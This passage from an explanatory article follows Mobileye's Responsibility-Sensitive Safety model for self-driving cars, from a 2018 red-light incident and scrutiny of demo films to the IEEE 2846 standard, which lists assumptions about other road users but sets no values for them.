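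### The red light

During the demonstration, an Israeli television crew filmed Mobileye's car running a red light. By Yoshida's account, the car slowed at the light and then drove through it. In a passage that Image Sensors World reproduced, she reported that Mobileye had fitted the traffic light with a wireless transponder for extra safety. The company said that the crew's wireless camera had interfered with the transponder's signal and that the software had no bug.

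Bachner (2018), in *Mobileye autonomous vehicle runs red light in Jerusalem*, reported instead that the car did not slow down and that Mobileye blamed transmitters on the roof for interfering with the car's sensors. Both reports rely on Mobileye's account of the cause.

The incident does not refute RSS. The model gives priority to the road with the green light, so if the car's software wrongly registers green, the RSS layer will give the AV priority. That is a sensing mistake, which the proof excludes. RSS also governs only how a car behaves towards other road users, so a car that crosses an empty junction on red breaks the law but not an RSS rule.

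The incident is more awkward for Mobileye's claims about sensing. If the car slowed because its cameras had detected the red light, a faulty signal from a device added for safety probably overrode a correct observation. That would be the kind of trouble Abuelsamid expected from combining systems. But the car had no radar or lidar, so the incident did not test true redundancy.

Traffic lights are a difficult case for that design. Radar and lidar cannot detect a light's colour, so a system built on them must get it from another source, such as a radio signal. If it gets the colour from the cameras, it is no longer independent of the camera system at junctions.

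### Frame by frame

Yoshida had a better chance to examine the car's perception in 2020, when Mobileye released two unedited films of drives through Jerusalem. Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* gives their lengths as 25 and 40 minutes and describes them as an exercise in transparency. According to Mobileye, the longer one uses a split screen to show views from a drone and from inside the car, along with a three-dimensional model of what the twelve cameras had detected, so a viewer can check the model against the street.

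Yoshida did this frame by frame. The findings reported here come from Mobileye's own summary, and the company had an obvious interest in a favourable one. According to Mobileye, EE Times was impressed overall, but Yoshida noted several "red flags". For example, the system seemed unable to tell a truck from a bus, and objects sometimes disappeared from the display. Yoshida asked several outside experts about these, and they did not regard them as potential problems. Shalev-Shwartz explained that an object could vanish from the display while the car's sensors still detected it, and that the algorithms allowed for the fact that things do not simply disappear.

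The experts' judgement is plausible for the truck and the bus. The safe-distance formula uses a vehicle's position, speed and braking, and confusing two large vehicles need not change any of these much. Shalev-Shwartz's answer is harder to assess because the films show only the display, not the data the car acted on.

Yoshida looked closely because Mobileye had just agreed to supply the Chinese carmaker Geely. Yoshida called this the first time that technology intended for self-driving vehicles was going directly into consumer cars with driver assistance. Careful viewing can reveal mistakes, but 65 minutes of film is too short to measure how rare they are. A system that failed once every ten hours would show no failures in either film about 90 percent of the time.

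### Redundancy and driverless cars in 2026

In 2018, Mobileye aimed to have its system in series production by 2021, in cars that could drive without supervision. It missed that date by years, but it built the other half of the design. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. I-Connect007 reported that in 2022 the company released a film of a night drive with both systems on board. Mobileye stopped developing its own next-generation lidar in September 2024, according to DoNews, but lidar remains part of the design.

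Mobileye still says tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate each system. Neither its true redundancy page nor its safety methodology page gives a measured rate at which the two systems fail together, which is the evidence Koopman asked for in 2017.

In October 2025, Mobileye (2025) expected driverless robotaxis to begin commercial service in 2026. By April 2026, more than 100 Volkswagen robotaxis with its technology were in road tests, according to DoNews. If 100 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would collect 365,000 hours a year. That is plenty to test each system to the 30,000-hour level, but the cars would need about 25 years to collect the 9 million hours required to rule out a 1 percent overlap.

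Mobileye is also becoming a robotaxi operator. Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reported that Mobileye would compete with the carmakers that buy its self-driving system. Ars Technica had predicted in 2018 that such a move would probably alienate those carmakers.

By the end of October 2026, Mobileye had still not reached its main goal of driving without a human at the wheel. Shashua, who plans to step down as chief executive, pointed to progress with permits and public deployments but called driverless operation "a critical milestone" that remained, according to Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026).

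## From company model to IEEE standard

The RSS formulas require values such as how hard the car in front may brake, and whoever chooses those values decides how much risk the car takes. Mobileye left the choice to regulators in the paper that introduced RSS. But regulators were unlikely to set values for a model that only one company used, so Intel tried to get the rest of the industry to support it.

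### Why Intel wanted a standard

Intel gave its public reasons for a standard in *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (2019). Regulators were under pressure to write rules for AVs, and the industry had no agreed way to judge whether an AV was safe. An AV's decisions come largely from AI software that its maker treats as a trade secret, so it is nearly impossible to compare different companies' cars. Shared rules for safe decisions would give regulators something to check.

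Intel also stood to gain. When RSS appeared, Claims Journal (2017) noted that an endorsed standard would speed up AV validation and so help Intel's chip business. The Drive's *Intel wants to use math to prove self-driving cars are safe* added that the proposal could help shield AV makers from blame in crashes with human-driven cars. In February 2020, Intel (2020) told the US Congress that RSS would be the starting point for the IEEE's work. In the same document, it encouraged Congress to prioritize ride-service fleets for exemptions from federal vehicle safety standards.

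Weast openly acknowledged the commercial interest. He told Yoshida in 2020 that unless companies began to make a positive contribution, "there may not be an automated vehicle industry for us to sell ...". This motive does not make the rules wrong, and any company able to write them would have had a similar one. The danger was that a supplier might define safety in a way its own products already met, or choose numbers that suited those products.

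### Faults, hazards and driving decisions

Carmakers already had ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronics and software that deals with malfunctions. In March 2019, Yoshida reported in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* that the standard's developers were creating a separate one, ISO 21448, for cars that become unsafe although nothing in them has broken. The new standard was titled "Safety of the Intended Functionality", or SOTIF. Riccardo Mariani, then Intel's chief functional safety technologist, told Yoshida that ISO 26262 was not enough and mentioned the Uber accident.

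ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, was originally going to be Part 14 of ISO 26262, according to Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*. Kurt Shuler, a vice president of the chip-technology company Arteris, told Yoshida that the decision to make it a separate standard had been a "close vote" and that sceptics had questioned the need for it. He thought SOTIF was useful and necessary but not sufficient, according to the extract in Arteris' *EE Times article, "AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262"* (2019).

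Suppose an AV runs into the car in front. If a software bug blocked the command to brake, the failure falls under ISO 26262. If low sun dazzled a camera that was working normally, it falls under ISO 21448. But the camera and brakes may have worked perfectly while the AV was following too closely. ISO 21448 gives developers a way to look for that hazard, but they still need to know how close is too close, and RSS is one answer. In a presentation on its later standard, IEEE (2022) similarly classed both ISO standards as process standards, which concern how a company develops and tests a car, and placed its own under the heading "driving safely".

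### Early adopters and a rival

By January 2019, Intel had some outside support for RSS. Intel (2019) announced that Valeo, a French car-parts supplier, would work with the company on standards and fund public research on RSS. The Chinese technology company Baidu had demonstrated the first open-source implementation, which Intel took as evidence that RSS was useful without Mobileye's technology. China ITS, an alliance for intelligent transport systems, had approved a proposal to base a safety standard on RSS.

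The Chinese project produced a standard, which Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* lists as 0116-2019. A slide in Perkins Coie's *Evaluating Challenges at the Intersection of Standard Setting and Fast Developing Technology* (2024) calls it the world's first standard based on RSS. Intel chaired the group that wrote the standard, so it is weaker evidence of independent approval than it may sound. Intel described China ITS as the standards body for the world's largest car market, while Mobileye's own page calls it an industry alliance.

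Support from other carmakers is more telling. Intel and ten other companies, among them BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, included RSS in the white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving*. ISO then adopted the paper as a technical report, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide*.

In March 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia announced its own safety model, Safety Force Field (SFF), which it called "first-of-its-kind". Shashua replied within days, in Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), that SFF was a close replica of RSS with new names. SFF uses the terms "unsafe situation", "safety procedure" and "reaction time" where RSS uses "dangerous situation", "proper response" and "response time". Shashua added that Nvidia had approached Mobileye in 2018 about working together and then backed out.

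Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv. He said Shashua was "a great man, but he is wrong in this matter", Baumer (2019) reported in *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*. The two companies used different mathematical methods to keep cars from causing accidents, and Huang thought the field should encourage new ideas.

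The parallels are close, though any model of worst-case braking needs a reaction time and a braking limit. Nvidia's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* does describe a difference in method, since SFF follows from one core principle and considers lengthwise and sideways movement together, while RSS defines a separate safe distance for each. On a more practical point, Shashua complained that Nvidia had not explained its safety procedure beyond one simple example, so nobody could judge how a car using it would drive. He ended by mentioning that Mobileye had obtained intellectual property rights in RSS, which fit poorly with its invitation to the whole industry to adopt the model.

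### The IEEE project

In December 2019, the IEEE approved project P2846, with Weast as chair of the working group. EE Times covered it under the headline *Intel Gets IEEE to Ask "How Safe Is Safe Enough" for AVs*. *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*, in Tom's Hardware, referred readers to an EE Times interview with Weast.

The project's title was then "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making". In its announcement, Intel promised a rules-based, formally verifiable mathematical model that any company could apply and local governments could adjust. It would come with a test method and tools for checking whether an AV conformed. Intel said the IEEE expected to publish a first version within a year.

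Mariani, who had spoken to Yoshida on Intel's behalf in March, endorsed the project in the same announcement. By then he was Nvidia's vice president of industry safety and vice president of standards activities at the IEEE Computer Society, one of the project's two sponsors. Nvidia soon joined the working group despite its dispute with Mobileye.

The group first met on 30 January 2020, according to IEEE, and its aim changed within months. In a status report covering March to June, IEEE (2020) reported a new title, "Assumptions for Models in Safety-Related Automated Vehicle Behavior". The group had revised its authorization request and now planned to describe the minimum assumptions to consider in any safety model. It still intended to define one example model. One task force was surveying existing models, including RSS and SFF, for common features.

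### Yoshida's questions to Weast

Yoshida's podcast interview with Weast came out on 9 October 2020, according to AspenCore's episode page, *CEO Interview* (2020). Weast spoke both as Mobileye's head of AV standards and as chair of the group deciding what to do with Mobileye's model.

The invitation had come from Weast's press office, which proposed "bumper bowling" as the subject. In the interview, the comparison was mainly about putting RSS into cars with human drivers. While automatic emergency braking acts when a crash is close, Weast described a system that would work continuously in the background, braking so lightly that the driver might not notice, or steering the car back into its lane. With sensors all around the car, it could also respond to dangers the driver had not seen. The idea was at least a year and a half old, since Shashua had mentioned a preventive system using RSS in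 his attack on Nvidia.

Light braking in good time keeps the car out of what RSS calls a dangerous situation, as the safe-distance formula shows. In the earlier example, two cars travel at 20 m/s and the rear one needs a gap of 40.4 m. If the front car slows to 18 m/s, the required gap grows to 45.1 m. Once the rear car has also slowed to 18 m/s, it needs only 34.1 m.

Yoshida then asked how a company in the IEEE group that had its own driving software would implement RSS. Weast said it wouldn't have to. Other companies had also contributed their safety models, and a company could build its own and still conform to the standard, as he expected RSS would. The standard would not require a particular chip or sensor either. This approach differed greatly from the single formal model Intel had announced ten months earlier, but Weast did not mention that the project had changed its title.

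Yoshida also asked whether companies like Waymo or Tesla were taking part. Weast did not mention Tesla but said that Waymo was his vice chair, that Uber was the secretary, and that more than 25 organizations had joined, including carmakers, suppliers, research institutions and some government representatives.

Films of Mobileye's car in Jerusalem showed it turning left across traffic by inching out until it had made an opening for itself, which Yoshida found too aggressive. She assumed that this behavior was built into the driving software and asked whether Mobileye would have to write a Chinese version. Weast replied that it would only need to change the values in the safety model. Israelis drive closer side by side than Americans do, so a car with values set for American driving might not be able to make some of the maneuvers in the films, and China could use a different set of values.

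The reasoning fits the view in Intel's *Digitizing the Social Contract for Safer Roads* (2019) that traffic law does not settle every encounter, so drivers also follow unspoken rules that benefit everyone. But people disagree about those rules even when they watch the same footage. In the follow-up column, *'Driving Policy' Meets Robocar Brains*, Shalev-Shwartz insists that the turn was normal in Israel "as well as in most western countries". The column calls that "a big stretch", since the car had blocked the road and forced an oncoming motorcycle to stop, and some EE Times readers had also objected.

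Shalev-Shwartz promised in the column that Mobileye could adjust RSS to different driving styles "without compromising safety". This is true only if the parameter values match how people in each place drive, because the proof does not cover a driver who brakes harder than the assumed limit.

Weast also told Yoshida that the group was on track for a first version by the end of the year. The group circulated an initial draft in that time, but moved the target for publication to the end of 2021 in its next status report (IEEE, 2021). A list of attributes common to the models the group had reviewed replaced the planned example model in the outline.

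### What IEEE 2846 requires

IEEE (2022) approved the standard, IEEE 2846-2022, on 24 March 2022 and published it on 22 April. Weast told Fierce Sensors in *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that about 30 organizations had taken part, with one vote each. The group drew on various papers, including RSS, according to the article.

The standard describes a set of common driving situations and lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a developer must consider in each. The simplest situation is an AV driving behind another vehicle. For this situation, the near-final draft that IEEE presented in January 2022 requires the developer to consider one assumption, that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than some maximum. The draft gives the maximum a symbol but no value.

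If there is also a vehicle behind the AV, the developer has to consider how fast that vehicle may accelerate, how hard it will brake at minimum, and how long its driver may take to react. These three limits and the first are the four in the RSS safe-distance formula. The draft contains the assumptions behind the formula but not the formula itself. A developer using RSS already makes these assumptions, and one using another model can conform by taking them into account in some other way.

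A developer might show this with a formal proof, simulation, or tests on a closed course or public roads. The standard describes these methods for information only, and the draft set no pass or fail criteria for them. The working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system and does not cover errors in perception or prediction. A regulator therefore could not use conformance to determine whether Mobileye's cameras and radar fail independently.

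Weast had suggested to Yoshida that a safety model could at least show which perception errors matter. An error matters if it could lead the car to break the model's rules. Misidentifying a mailbox in a park 300 m away, for example, has no bearing on safety. Engineers still have to find the errors before they can use the model to sort them.

### Who sets the numbers

The standard's main test for an assumption is whether the behavior is "reasonably foreseeable", which the draft defined as technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". That definition can cover a wide range of behavior. IEEE presented a review of 30 technical documents on how road users move. The top speed in one study of walking was 1.8 m/s, while the highest figure for a jaywalker was 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the best sprinters ever run. A pedestrian 3 m from the car's path would reach it in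 1.7 seconds at the lower speed and a quarter of a second at the higher one. A car that allowed for the higher speed could hardly drive past a pavement. Weast made the same point to Fierce Sensors, saying that perfect safety would require AVs to drive at 5 mph or slower, or not at all.

For the car in front, the choice matters less dramatically but on every journey. With the other values from the earlier example, the rear car at 20 m/s would need these gaps:

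| Hardest braking expected of the car in front | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 25.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |

The last value comes from a German rule that lets an AV assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². IEEE presented this as one of only two such assumptions in regulation at the time. The other was a UN rule for automated lane keeping, which counts any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. As quoted, however, the UN rule covers the automated car's own braking, not what it may assume about other vehicles.

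In its 2020 piece on the Jerusalem films, Mobileye wrote that regulators and standards organizations help set the parameters of RSS. Two years later, the IEEE standard provided no values for them. After the standard was approved, Weast said the next step was to work with regulators on the values, since governments should set such limits just as they set speed limits, according to IEEE's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*. The comparison is a good one, because setting a speed limit also means accepting some risk so that people can get where they are going. But until regulators choose the values, developers have to, and they have a commercial reason to prefer shorter gaps.

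The working group has since written guidance for making that choice. IEEE 3321-2024 covers how to work out which assumptions apply to a situation, update them as it develops, and check the chosen values against safety targets. An amendment, 2846a-2025, adds situations such as merging lanes and lane changes, and advice on combining simple situations into more complex ones. It does not prescribe how an AV should behave in them, according to IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*. The IEEE has approved the amendment (draft listed under IEEE, 2025), but the group's page still lists it as pending publication.

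Weast told Fierce Sensors that the group had presented the 2022 standard to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, the US road safety agency and officials in China. Presenting it to regulators does not mean they adopted it. In November 2024, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua began their account of Mobileye's safety methodology with almost the same question as the 2019 EE Times headline, how safe is safe enough, and wrote that it "remains unsettled".

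### How the result compares with Intel's promises

| Intel's announcement, December 2019 | The standard, April 2022 |
|---|---|
| A formal, rules-based mathematical model | A minimum list of assumptions, with examples of their use |
| Open to any technology | Yes, and to any safety model that considers the assumptions |
| Adjustable by local governments | Yes, because it fixes no values |
| A test method and tools to check conformance | Suggested methods, with no pass or fail criteria in the near-final draft |
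| First version within a year | Two years and four months |

The IEEE did not adopt Intel's model as its standard. In 2019, Tom's Hardware had speculated that the IEEE might vindicate RSS against Nvidia's SFF or "depoliticize" it. The outcome was closer to the second, since the group reviewed both models and required neither. But Intel did persuade competitors, including Nvidia and Waymo, to agree on the central idea of RSS, that an AV should rely on stated limits to other people's behavior. For anyone worried about a supplier defining safety to suit itself, this is a better result than the one Intel announced.

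Weast's statements to Yoshida in October 2020 have proved more accurate than the announcement. He correctly said that companies could keep their own models and that the assumptions were probably the most important part. His timetable was wrong, unless by a first version he meant only a draft. Yoshida's question about Jerusalem and China concerned what the group left open. Because the standard sets no values for the assumptions, it cannot determine whether a car may push its way into a left turn.
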